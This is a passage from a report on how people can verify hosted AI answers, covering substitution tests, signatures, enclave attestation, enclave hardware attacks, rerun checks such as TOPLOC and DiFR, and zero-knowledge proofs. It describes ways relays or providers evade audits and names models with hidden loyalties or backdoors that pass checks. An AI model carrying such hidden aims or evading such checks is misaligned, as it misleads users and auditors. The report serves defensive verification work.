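The method also requires the model to answer immediately, so Bruckner left out models that always reason first. Wu's team tried to turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through the official services, but neither allowed it. So the cheapest test, as published, doesn't cover the models people now pay the most to use.

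Checks can be stronger if the provider helps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose putting a secret pattern in the reasoning summary that a chatbot shows beside its answer. An auditor with the key can check whether the pattern belongs to the advertised model. This certifies only the summary, so a dishonest service could still take the summary from one model and the answer from another.

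### Why rare and targeted changes escape

If the relay in the example above sends only one question in ten to the substitute, about 68% of its answers will be 7, instead of 70%. With 100 answers from each side, the alarm goes off about 5% of the time, hardly more often than for a relay that makes no substitutions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the substitution, the auditor would need about 8,400 answers from each side.

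Wu and colleagues found the same problem when they mixed real answers from different models. Their test always detected the swap when Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Claude Opus 5. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra, the test detected it only 4% of the time. That rose to 77.7% when Luna supplied half. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers chose their questions using answers from the same substitutes.

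One of the relays Wu's team tested may have been sending some questions to an older model. It passed the first round. In the second, it sometimes claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, and at other times answered the same question correctly. Switching between models would produce these mixed answers, but the team couldn't confirm that this was happening.

A dishonest relay that knows the auditor's questions can also send those to the real model and everything else to the substitute. Bruckner's questions are harder to recognise because they look like ordinary chat and an auditor can rephrase them endlessly. But a relay could get around this by sending every very short question to the real model, which would cost it little.

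None of these methods is designed to find a relay that uses the right model but edits a few answers. If the relay removes bleeding warnings only when someone mentions warfarin, a test with random numbers, colours and coin flips will find nothing wrong. An auditor would have to guess the subject first, and then show that the missing warning wasn't due to chance.

### Signed answers

A provider's digital signature would show whether an answer had changed since signing, without anyone having to guess the subject or collect thousands of answers. According to Crosley, Liu's team knew of no major provider that signed the commands its models produce. The relays in Wu's study offered no signatures either.

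*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes how providers could add signatures to the message format that many AI services already use. The app sends its question with a random number and a request for a signature. The provider hashes the question and the random number, hashes the complete answer, and signs the two hashes together. The app then hashes the question it sent and the answer it received, checks that both match the signed hashes, and verifies the signature with the provider's public key.

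The hash of the answer exposes any edit to its text, and the hash of the question exposes changes to the request. If a relay adds its own instructions or requests a cheaper model, the signature will be for a different question from the one the app sent. The random number stops a relay from reusing an answer that the provider signed earlier. A relay could also remove the signature, so the app has to reject any answer without one. Some relays add harmless details, such as a tracking number, which the app can leave out of the check as long as it still checks everything that matters.

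Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, so the provider links the pieces in a chain of hashes. It combines a hash of the question with the hash of the first piece and hashes the result, then combines that result with the hash of the second piece, and so on. The provider signs the last value, which depends on every piece and on their order. If a relay drops a piece or swaps two, the app computes a different value from the one signed. If the relay cuts off the end, where a warning might be, the final signature is missing. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so that the app can check the part it received of an interrupted answer.

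Some changes on the way are legitimate. A pharmacy might have its chatbot's answers translated into Thai and then shortened for small screens, and the provider's signature would then no longer match the text. AEX handles this with signed receipts. Suppose the provider signs an answer whose hash is 4. The translation service signs a receipt recording that it changed the text with hash 4 into one with hash 9, and the shortening service signs a receipt for the change from 9 to 6. The app checks that each receipt starts from the hash that the previous step produced, and that the text it received has the hash 6. If someone else changed the text, one of these checks fails. Services that rewrite the question can sign similar receipts.

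The receipts record who changed the text but not how. The app can check the chain without seeing the original answer, and Guan says that a valid chain doesn't make a change correct or reasonable. If the shortening service cuts the warning about bleeding, every signature is still valid. The pharmacy's customers would be better protected if they could also open the provider's original text.

*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes that providers sign only the parts of a response that an agent acts on. Relays often reformat messages for harmless reasons, and signing less of the response makes this less likely to invalidate the signature. For software that runs commands, this may be the more practical choice. It would do little for someone reading about ibuprofen, because the sentences they read would presumably be unsigned.

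Like any signature, an AEX signature can't reveal what a dishonest provider did before signing, such as switching to a cheaper model. Guan doesn't claim that AEX shows whether an answer is true or which weights produced it. Identifying the weights would take other tools, such as protected hardware or proofs of the computation. The app also needs a reliable list of which keys belong to which providers. Otherwise, a relay could alter answers and sign them with its own key.

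A signature is useful even when the provider is dishonest, because the provider can't easily deny the answer later. Today, if a customer complains that a chatbot recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, the company can suggest that the customer made it up. If the answer were signed, a journalist or a court could check the text without trusting the customer, which would give the provider a reason to be more careful.

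Readers won't check signatures, so they depend on the app to do it. An app maker who wants to mislead them can have the app check the signature, find it valid and then display something else. Signatures therefore protect the app maker from relays better than they protect readers from the app maker. Protecting readers fully would require a separate program to check the text on the screen. So far, Guan has tested AEX only on a local prototype.

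### Copies, screenshots and marks

Many people see only copies of AI answers, such as a pasted paragraph in an email or a screenshot on social media. An altered copy looks exactly like a real one. Anyone can change a pasted paragraph, and anyone who knows how to edit a web page in their browser can change an answer before taking a screenshot.

A signature could expose such an edit, but only if it is included with the copy. A screenshot doesn't preserve the signature, so the person sharing it would have to add a link or code that leads to the signed text. The signature also covers the whole answer, so even an accurately quoted sentence fails the check unless the rest of the answer is included.

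Under AEX, a person checking an answer also needs the original question. Sharing the question could be embarrassing if it was about someone's health, but it can prevent deception. When users of X got Grok to repeat accusations against Elon Musk that were in their profiles, Grok did write the posts, so a signature on the answers alone would have made the screenshots more convincing. The question would have shown that a user had asked Grok to repeat the text.

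The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-made text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them. The mark shows whether an AI made something, but not whether anyone has changed it since.

In text, the mark can be a pattern in the choice of words. Suppose the model slightly favours words from a secret list that covers half of ordinary usage. A normal text of 300 words would contain about 150 words from the list, and a marked one might contain 200. If someone deletes "not" from the marked text, at least 199 of the remaining 299 words are still on the list, and the detector still reports that an AI wrote it. Designers want marks to survive small edits, because otherwise anyone could remove them by changing a few words. A signature, by contrast, has to fail after any edit. An answer altered to tell people on warfarin to take ibuprofen would therefore fail a signature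 check but still be detected as AI-written.

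## Protected hardware that reports which software is running

A provider's signature doesn't show which model wrote an answer, and tests of the answers can miss a substitute. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to distinguish four models from *quantised* copies, which store the weights with fewer digits to make them cheaper to run. Four classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.65% of the time, about as often as guessing. Asking a model its name didn't help much either, because a line in the system prompt could usually make it name another company's model. Cai and colleagues suggest instead getting the evidence from the hardware that runs the model.

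### How the check works

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an area in a computer that the rest of the computer can't get into. Normally, whoever controls a server's operating system can read and change everything in its memory. With an enclave, the chip keeps part of the memory separate and usually encrypts it, so even the server's administrators can't read or alter the program running there, though they can still switch it off.

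Suppose a chatbot runs in an enclave, and a user's app is about to send it the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads into the enclave. Engineers call this hash a *measurement*. Real measurements are long, but say this one is 7c41. The enclave also creates a key for encrypted connections, and the hash of that key is 93ab. The app sends a random number, 5820. The chip produces the attestation by putting all three values into a short statement and signing it with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.

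The app then checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement is 7c41, the hash it already has for the approved software. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent and that 93ab matches the key of the connection it is using. If any check fails, the app doesn't send the question.

Without the random number, an attacker could save a genuine attestation and reuse it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes this fault in a system that Meta was about to launch. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have impersonated it indefinitely. Without the hash of the connection key, a dishonest server could present an honest server's attestation as its own and receive the questions itself.

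Large models run mainly on graphics processors, so these need protection too. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a chat system in which the user's computer also checks that the graphics processor, an NVIDIA H100, is genuine and in its protected mode.

### Why outsiders have to rebuild the software

The measurement 7c41 identifies a file but doesn't describe it. If the provider chooses the number and nobody else can see the software, a successful check shows only that the server runs whatever the provider chose, which could be a program that deletes warnings about bleeding.

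The number becomes useful when independent people can read the source code, the text that programmers write, and turn it into the file that the server runs. If the hash of their file is also 7c41, the server is running the code they read. But two people who start from the same source code often get files with different hashes, because the tools insert details such as dates and folder names. Developers have to remove all such differences to get what engineers call a *reproducible build*. Trail of Bits credits Meta with progress on this but says that full reproducibility remains difficult.

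The measurement also has to cover everything that can change how the software behaves. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them serious. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip computed the measurement. A dishonest employee could have used those settings to run extra code in the enclave, and the attestation would still have been valid. The auditors worried mainly about someone copying messages, but the same access could have let someone rewrite answers. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, and gave its reasons.

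A chatbot's system prompt could easily be stored in a settings file like that. If the provider leaves the prompt out of the measurement, it can rewrite the prompt every hour and users' apps will still receive 7c41.

### How a public log prevents private versions

Even if experts have examined the software with measurement 7c41, the provider could give one journalist an app that accepts a different measurement and connect it to a server running different software. A *transparency log* makes this much harder to do secretly. It is a public list of measurements that the provider can add to but can't delete from without being noticed. If the app accepts only software whose measurement is on the list, the provider has to add the measurement of the journalist's special version, where everyone can see it.

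The app can check that an entry is on the list without downloading the whole list. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. To show that an entry is on the list, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the app uses these to recompute the final hash. This takes three hashes for a list of eight entries and 20 for a list of a million. Deleting or changing an entry would change the final hash. The app stores the most recent final hash it received and requests proof that the new list only adds to the old one.

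The log's operator could still keep two complete lists and show the second one only to the journalist. Each list would be internally consistent, so the journalist's app couldn't detect the trick. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that detecting it takes outside observers who compare the lists that different people are shown. It also helps if another company keeps the log. According to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*, WhatsApp checks measurements against a log at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, so Meta couldn't easily keep a second list by itself.

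### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements are in a public log can open it. Apple's staff can't log in to a running server, even during an outage, and nobody can load additional code onto it. Apple protects the model files against changes in the same way as the code.

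Apple also tries to prevent attacks on particular people. The device leaves the user's identity out of the information that directs a request to a server, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Someone who secretly altered one server would receive a small share of all requests but couldn't choose whose. This protection is valuable because researchers are much less likely to discover a false answer that only one judge or journalist gets.

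Outsiders can't check everything, though. Apple publishes the finished software but only some of the source code, so researchers often have to work out what a program does from machine code. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools Apple offers them for this and the rewards it pays for finding flaws. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding it to the log. A harmful release could run for that long before anyone outside Apple could examine it, although Apple couldn't quietly remove it from the log. Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking.

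In June 2026 Apple announced it was extending the system to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident ledger of all the hardware involved. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple bases attestation on at least two independent manufacturers. InfoQ (2026) explains that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA and Google couldn't get past the check. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Users see very little of this beyond a request for permission to send data to Google's servers, shown in 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026).

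### Which chatbots offer this to ordinary users

The clearest example among the large chatbots is Meta AI. On 13 May 2026, Meta began offering private, temporary, text-only conversations with its chatbot in WhatsApp (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). They run on the system that Trail of Bits audited, and the app checks the attestation automatically. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* (Barczentewicz) praises the design but notes that Meta hasn't fully kept its promises to give outside researchers access. Those researchers therefore don't yet have everything they need to judge the software.

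OpenAI is further behind. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company announced a trial of attested hardware with a small group of business customers. Ordinary ChatGPT users got a different feature in October, which hides chosen conversations behind a PIN. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the feature doesn't change how OpenAI stores those conversations or uses them for training.

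The post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says Google also has such a system in production and Anthropic is probably building one. But apparently neither company offers attestation for ordinary conversations in the Gemini and Claude apps. The post also says users can't yet fully verify any of these systems and still have to trust the chip makers and the people who run other parts of the service.

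Companies present these systems mainly as privacy features. They also help with integrity, because someone who can't access the text usually can't edit it.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100 graphics processor, Zhu and colleagues found that protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor, so it matters less when the graphics processor does more work on each piece of data. Proofs that need no trusted chip are far slower.

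### AEGIS, a relay that can't read the messages it carries

Apple and Meta use attestation for their own services. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes AEGIS, a relay that uses attestation to protect people from the relay's own operator by handling messages only inside an enclave. The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud. Unlike signed answers, AEGIS doesn't require the provider to change anything.

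A small program on the user's computer checks the relay's attestation before sending anything. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, where the relay's code passes the question unchanged to the provider over a second encrypted connection. The answer comes back the same way. The rest of the relay, which handles accounts and billing, runs outside the enclave and exchanges only labels, login codes and usage figures with it. An operator therefore can't delete "not" from an answer about ibuprofen or secretly substitute a cheaper model. The user's request names the model, and when the researchers had the operator's software supply a different name, the request still went out as the user had written it.

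The operator still sees the provider, the number of tokens, the size and timing of every message, and the user's login code for the relay. It chooses which account to use and which of a few approved destinations gets the question. It can also refuse service or cut an answer short, but the user's program will treat a shortened answer as incomplete.

Sizes and timing can reveal a lot about an answer. The answer arrives in small pieces, so the operator can estimate the length of each token, and earlier research has reconstructed text from such lengths. According to the AEGIS paper, a relay's operator would be especially well placed to do this. AEGIS is therefore better at preventing changes than at keeping content private.

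The code that users have to trust is 851 lines long, so one person could read it all. By a broader count it is 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source system. The researchers planted ten faults in the code, one at a time, and asked two AI coding agents to find them. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm about the clean version. This is encouraging, but ten faults is a small sample, and a careful attacker would disguise theirs. The 851 lines also leave out other software that the code depends on, including a toolkit for running enclaves.

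AEGIS adds a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay adds 3.7 milliseconds without an enclave, so the protection adds about two milliseconds. A request of one megabyte takes 52 milliseconds longer. Since the model takes about a second to reply, most users wouldn't notice the delay.

AEGIS assumes the provider is honest. If OpenAI secretly answered with a weaker model, AEGIS would deliver that model's answer unchanged. The assumption also has to cover OpenRouter, one of the three services the researchers connected, which is itself a relay. OpenRouter receives the text in readable form, and AEGIS can't check what it does with it. The researchers suggest that each relay in a chain could require an attestation from the next, but their prototype doesn't do this.

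### The hardware attacks of 2025

Attestation works only if the chip's secrets stay protected. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks showing that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection with cheap equipment.

According to Intel, the Battering RAM attack let an attacker read and write memory protected by SGX, the company's older enclave technology. The attack also worked against AMD's protection. KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind the research, says the equipment costs under 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. The university says attackers could get the necessary access through data centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

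WireTap read secrets from SGX memory, including the keys that sign attestations. The attack only reads data, but for attestation this is as bad as changing it, because anyone who has the key can sign a false statement that particular software is running.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) did the same to newer servers. The researchers took a signing key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, which let them forge attestations. They also passed off the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own, so they could run language model chat software without any protection and still pass the NVIDIA check. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from a protected program. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the server's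 operating system.

These requirements rule out most hackers, who can't get into the building. They are a much smaller obstacle for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, since it already controls the building and the operating system. Users would most like to check that company. AEGIS is in a better position because the relay's operator rents a machine in Amazon's data centre and presumably can't touch it, so users have to trust Amazon's physical security instead of the operator's.

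Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't meant to protect against attacks that require physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica report, says that NVIDIA excludes these attacks too and that none of the three companies makes this prominent. Intel did publish the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It also recommended a setting on its newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists those processors as affected by TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update can't fix the memory encryption in current chips.

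Some services now check where a chip is, or accept only specific chips they know are in secure buildings. Apple inspects its own servers' components before sealing the machines and fits a switch that detects tampering. Attestation from two manufacturers should make forgery harder, but a verifier must also check that both attestations come from the same machine, as the borrowed NVIDIA attestation shows. It probably also helps if one company controls the software and another controls the building, as with Apple's requests on Google's servers, because each would then find it harder to tamper alone.

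Some newer attacks work without physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) discusses research in which a malicious cloud company could infer data from a protected machine by watching how it uses shared parts of the chip. The attack threatens privacy more than integrity, and Intel says developers can prevent it by writing the protected software differently.

### A biased model can pass every check

Attestation identifies the software that is running, but it doesn't show whether that software is fair or safe. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to play down the risk of bleeding from warfarin, runs it in an enclave, publishes all the code and logs every release. Even if nobody attacks the hardware and the attestation is valid, a person taking warfarin still gets bad advice.

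With AEGIS, people can reduce this problem by reading 851 lines of code. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and auditors with access to the weights have still missed hidden aims. Even a published and attested model may therefore contain a secret loyalty. The chip's measurement also doesn't cover retrieved web pages, because they arrive after it has measured the software. An attested chatbot could have repeated Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking as easily as any other chatbot.

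Instructions are easier to judge because people can read them. If xAI had included Grok's complete system prompt in the measured software and published each version, the change on the night of 14 May 2025 would have required a new entry in the log. Users would also have known that Grok received the published text, which they couldn't confirm from xAI's copies on GitHub. They would still have had to judge whether the instructions were fair.

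If the measurement covers the weights, attestation can also show that a model has stayed the same. With a log of measurements, Ceylan's team could have checked whether OpenAI changed the model during their two-week study, without OpenAI revealing the weights. Attestation would also make audits more useful, because an auditor could publish the measurement of the model it examined, and a user's app could check that the same model was answering the question about ibuprofen.

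## Proofs and repeat runs that check the computation

People who rely on attestation have to trust the chip's maker. They can avoid this by checking the computation itself, most simply by running the model on their own computer.

### Running a downloaded model

Some developers publish their models' weights. A clinic that wants a chatbot for questions about drugs could download such a model, hash the file and compare the result with the hash the developer published. If the two match, the clinic has the same weights as everyone else, provided it got the published hash from somewhere other than the download site.

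Running the model locally removes many opportunities for tampering. No provider can add a hidden system prompt, sell placement in the answers or switch to a more flattering model, and no relay handles the text. The clinic writes its own instructions and sets the sampling temperature. If it asks about warfarin again next year, it can be sure the weights are the same.

The clinic still downloads whatever the developer, or someone who tampered with the training, put into the weights. That can include a backdoor, a slant from state media, or a trained refusal to discuss certain politicians. If the clinic lets the model search the web, its searches can also return planted pages. The clinic also has to trust its own staff, who can now edit the system prompt, and the software that runs the model.

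Size is another obstacle. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Many people would have to choose a smaller model, which may know less about drug interactions, or pay a company to run the large one. Published weights are still useful in that case. As *zkComposer* (2026) points out, anyone who has the weights can rerun a question and check the answer, so a university or a consumer group could test a company's answers for people who can't.

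### Why two honest runs can differ

A model's answers to the same question can vary even at temperature zero, when the software makes no random draws, which makes repeat runs harder to use as a check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

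The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

On a busy server, the order of the additions depends partly on how many other people's questions the chip is processing. The order also varies between chips and between software. This usually has no visible effect. But when two next words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. So a rerun that produces different wording does not prove tampering.

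Thinking Machines Lab showed that providers can eliminate much of this variation. It wrote versions of the basic calculations that give the same result however busy the server is. With the same weights, software and type of chip, a checker can then rerun the question and see whether the two texts match, which would reveal even a missing "not". In practice, providers use several types of chip and their own fast software, which an outsider can't easily copy, so checkers have to allow for some variation. They measure how much untampered runs differ on different equipment and flag a run only if it differs by more than that.

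### TOPLOC's record of the model's inner values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations instead of words. Once every 32 tokens, the provider's software takes the activations from the model's last layer and keeps the 128 largest, along with their positions. It keeps the largest because rounding mainly disturbs small values. The software packs them into a 258-byte record, so the records for a 320-token answer total less than three kilobytes.

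The checker needs the weights, the question and the answer. It feeds the whole text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token, and compares the resulting values with the recorded ones. Computers store each value in two parts, its rough size and its digits. The checker accepts a record if the sizes differ for at most 38 of the 128 values and the digits are close enough on average.

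In tests with different graphics processors and different software, honest runs never had more than 28 mismatched sizes. When the researchers ran one model and claimed to have run another, there were at least 125. They also added hidden system prompts. A prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement in answers about health caused at least 95 mismatches, one to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty caused at least 74, and a very short one to praise tacos caused at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues set the limit of 38 after looking at the errors in some of the same tests, which may make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, but the highest count for an honest run (28) was still well below the lowest for a dishonest one (67).

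Few other methods have been shown to catch a hidden advertising prompt. However, the checker must know which prompt the provider is supposed to use, since an authorised prompt would change the activations just as much. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes to a prompt, or a little extra training, are significantly harder to detect.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC. Computers belonging to many different people generated text to help train a model, and the project used TOPLOC to check that they were running the right model. Checking took as little as a hundredth of the time that generation did. The checkers could save more time by checking only some batches, chosen at random. Contributors didn't know which batches would be checked and faced a penalty for bad ones, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

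Karvonen and colleagues point out a serious gap in TOPLOC. It can show that the right model processed an answer, but not that the model wrote it. A provider can write any text, run it through the genuine model afterwards and record the activations. If an employee deletes "not" from an answer about ibuprofen and then makes the record from the edited text, the checker will find nothing wrong.

### How DiFR replays the random choices

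DiFR closes much of this gap by repeating the random draw. The software gets its random numbers from a *seed*, a starting number that determines all the others. Suppose that after "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin is", the model gives "risky" a score of 3.0, "sometimes" 2.0 and "fine" 0.4, which correspond to probabilities of about 70%, 25% and 5%. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the word with the highest total. If the seed produces 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the totals are 3.2, 2.9 and 0.9, and the model writes "risky".

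A checker that uses the same weights, prompt and seed as the provider will get almost exactly the same totals. If the provider's answer contains "fine" instead of the word the checker expected, the checker finds a gap of 2.3 between the two words' totals. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.01, but it is unlikely to explain one this large.

The provider only has to store the text and the seed. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. When the researchers replaced a model's 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones, DiFR distinguished it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, even with false alarms limited to 1%. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, in which the provider compresses the model's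 working memory of the conversation.

A dishonest provider can change more without being detected when the check accepts a wider range of equipment. When the honest runs came from different kinds of graphics processor, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 for the largest of the three models. Karvonen and colleagues also offer a version that records compressed activations and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, though, this version can't show that the model wrote the text.

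Averages work well for finding a fault that affects the whole answer, but they can hide a single changed word. To find one, a checker should probably focus more on the largest gap. When Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that made the software choose 1 token in 100 almost at random, scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked better. They didn't test deliberate edits. Still, if a patient and a provider disagree about one answer, and an auditor has the weights, the prompt and the seed, rerunning that answer may be the best available test for a missing "not".

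Providers could use the same methods to find their own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some people who wrote in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A company that regularly reran a sample of its answers would probably have noticed the bug sooner.

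Outsiders can't run any of these checks without the weights, because they have no model to rerun. TOPLOC and DiFR therefore suit open models, companies that want to check themselves, and auditors whom a company trusts with its weights. Users of a closed model have to rely on statistical tests of its answers. Even with an open model, the checker needs the company running it to reveal its seeds and how it draws tokens. At temperature zero the checker doesn't need a seed, so anyone with a copy of the model can test a company today. But a dishonest company could use the real model for questions asked at temperature zero and a different one for the rest.

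### Proving a run without revealing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* is meant for cases where the model's weights must stay secret. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a model with specific committed weights produced a given answer to a given question.

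A person can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns normally takes a billion small multiplications. To check the result, someone can pick 1,000 random numbers, multiply both the claimed result and the original tables by them, and see whether the outcomes agree. This takes only three million multiplications, and if the result contains any mistake, the outcomes will almost certainly differ. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe this as a quick test for someone who can see the numbers. Zero-knowledge proofs are far more elaborate, but they also test long calculations at random points, and they use commitments so that the checker doesn't have to see the numbers.

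In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the provider first publishes a hash that commits it to all of the model's weights. It then runs the model and commits to the activations that pass from each layer to the next. After that, it makes a separate proof for every layer, and the checker verifies them all.

In a model with two layers, the hash of the input might be 11, the hash of the data passed between the layers 58, and the hash of the answer 73. The first proof shows that the committed weights of layer one turn the data behind 11 into the data behind 58, and the second shows that those of layer two turn the data behind 58 into the data behind 73. The checker verifies both proofs, checks that the second starts from the hash where the first ended, and checks that the answer's hash is 73. A provider that used weights that were cheaper to run for layer two couldn't make a valid second proof. For a model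 with 32 layers, Wang puts the chance of a false proof passing at about 3 in 10 trillion trillion trillion, if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold.

The checker never sees the weights or the activations. The provider can also hide the question from an outside auditor, which matters if the question is about somebody's health, but the provider still reads it.

These proofs work with whole numbers, so developers usually have to build a simplified copy of the model. Wang replaces some of the model's functions with tables of 65,536 precomputed values and finds almost no loss of accuracy. But Lim and Yong's early copy of one small model rounded its inner values so heavily that it wrote nonsense. After they fixed this, the copy chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. A valid proof shows only that the copy ran correctly. If a company answers its customers with the original,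 the proof is about a slightly different model from the one they used.

A proof also cannot show that the weights are good, since a model with a secret loyalty can produce valid proofs. Lim and Yong note that a commitment identifies particular weights, "not a marketing name", so someone independent still has to confirm that the committed weights belong to the advertised model.

### How long the proofs take

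Generating a proof takes much longer than generating the answer. Karvonen and colleagues mention a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove each token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

Newer systems are much faster, though mostly on small models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves the computation behind whole answers from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Gemma 3, a more recent Google model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026) proves randomly chosen parts of the computation and also covers the hidden system prompt.

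| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Time to check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK (Wang) | Single layers, up to a sixth of GPT-2's width | 94 seconds for the widest complete layer; about 14 minutes projected for one pass through GPT-2 | 1.7 seconds for the slower half of that layer | Weights, activations and, if wanted, the question |
| DeepProve (Gailly and colleagues) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | One minute for 174 tokens (GPT-2) or 86 tokens (Gemma 3) | 1 to 3.7 seconds | By design, everything except the claim being proved |
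| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Qwen3-0.6B, with about 600 million parameters | 450 seconds for 153 samples from one answer | 10.8 seconds | Weights, activations, system prompt and hidden reasoning |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different computers and proved different things. NanoZK's time for GPT-2 is a projection for faster hardware, and one pass through the model produces only one new token. The abstract of an earlier version, *NANOZK*, gave 43 seconds for a proof "on GPT-2 scale transformers", but Wang's longer paper shows that this time, which includes preparation, covers only part of one layer.

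DeepProve is the most practical of the three for short answers. At the speeds in the table, it would handle 300 tokens in a little under two minutes with GPT-2 and three and a half minutes with Gemma 3. When Gailly and colleagues split the work across several machines, they reached 1,855 tokens a minute.

FlashProve-Next doesn't need a simplified copy. The provider answers with its normal software, which records inner values along the way, and a separate program later proves that the sampled pieces of the calculation are correct to within rounding. Including some preparation that isn't counted in the 450 seconds, the total is about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as the model took to answer. Song also tried a model with 4 billion parameters. That run took 160 seconds but used only six samples instead of 153, so it shows that the software can handle a larger model but gives little evidence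 of security.

Checks that allow for rounding can also make honest providers look like cheats. With suitable settings, none of 392,928 pieces of calculation done honestly on two small models fell outside Song's limits. But with a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of calculation in one of the models fell outside them, so an honest provider that kept the default would appear to be cheating.

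Song cites an earlier system by another team, FlashProve, that has produced proofs for a larger model, with 400 billion parameters, but took about 72 times as long as ordinary software needs to read the prompt. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August 2026 a start-up called Attestable said it had made such proofs practical, for up to 16,000 tokens. Some fast systems do not keep the model's weights fully secret. *Sable* (2026) warns that each of its proofs reveals a little about them, and that someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could recover a closed model's weights, so it recommends the proofs only for open models.

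People won't wait ten minutes for a proof during a casual chat. Wang intends the proofs for medical and legal decisions, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, and for audits done after the system has answered.

### A secret prompt with a public identifier

Companies often want to keep their system prompts secret, and xAI's experience shows that a published prompt may not match the one the model receives. Song's design lets a provider keep its prompt secret while making any change to it detectable.

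The provider makes a commitment to the prompt and a few other settings, hashes it together with its commitments to the weights, and publishes the final hash as the identifier of the whole model. Say the commitment to the weights is 40, the commitment to the prompt is 17, and the identifier is 8e2. If an employee adds "Recommend our sponsor's painkiller first" to the prompt, the commitment to the prompt changes to 93 and the identifier to 5b7.

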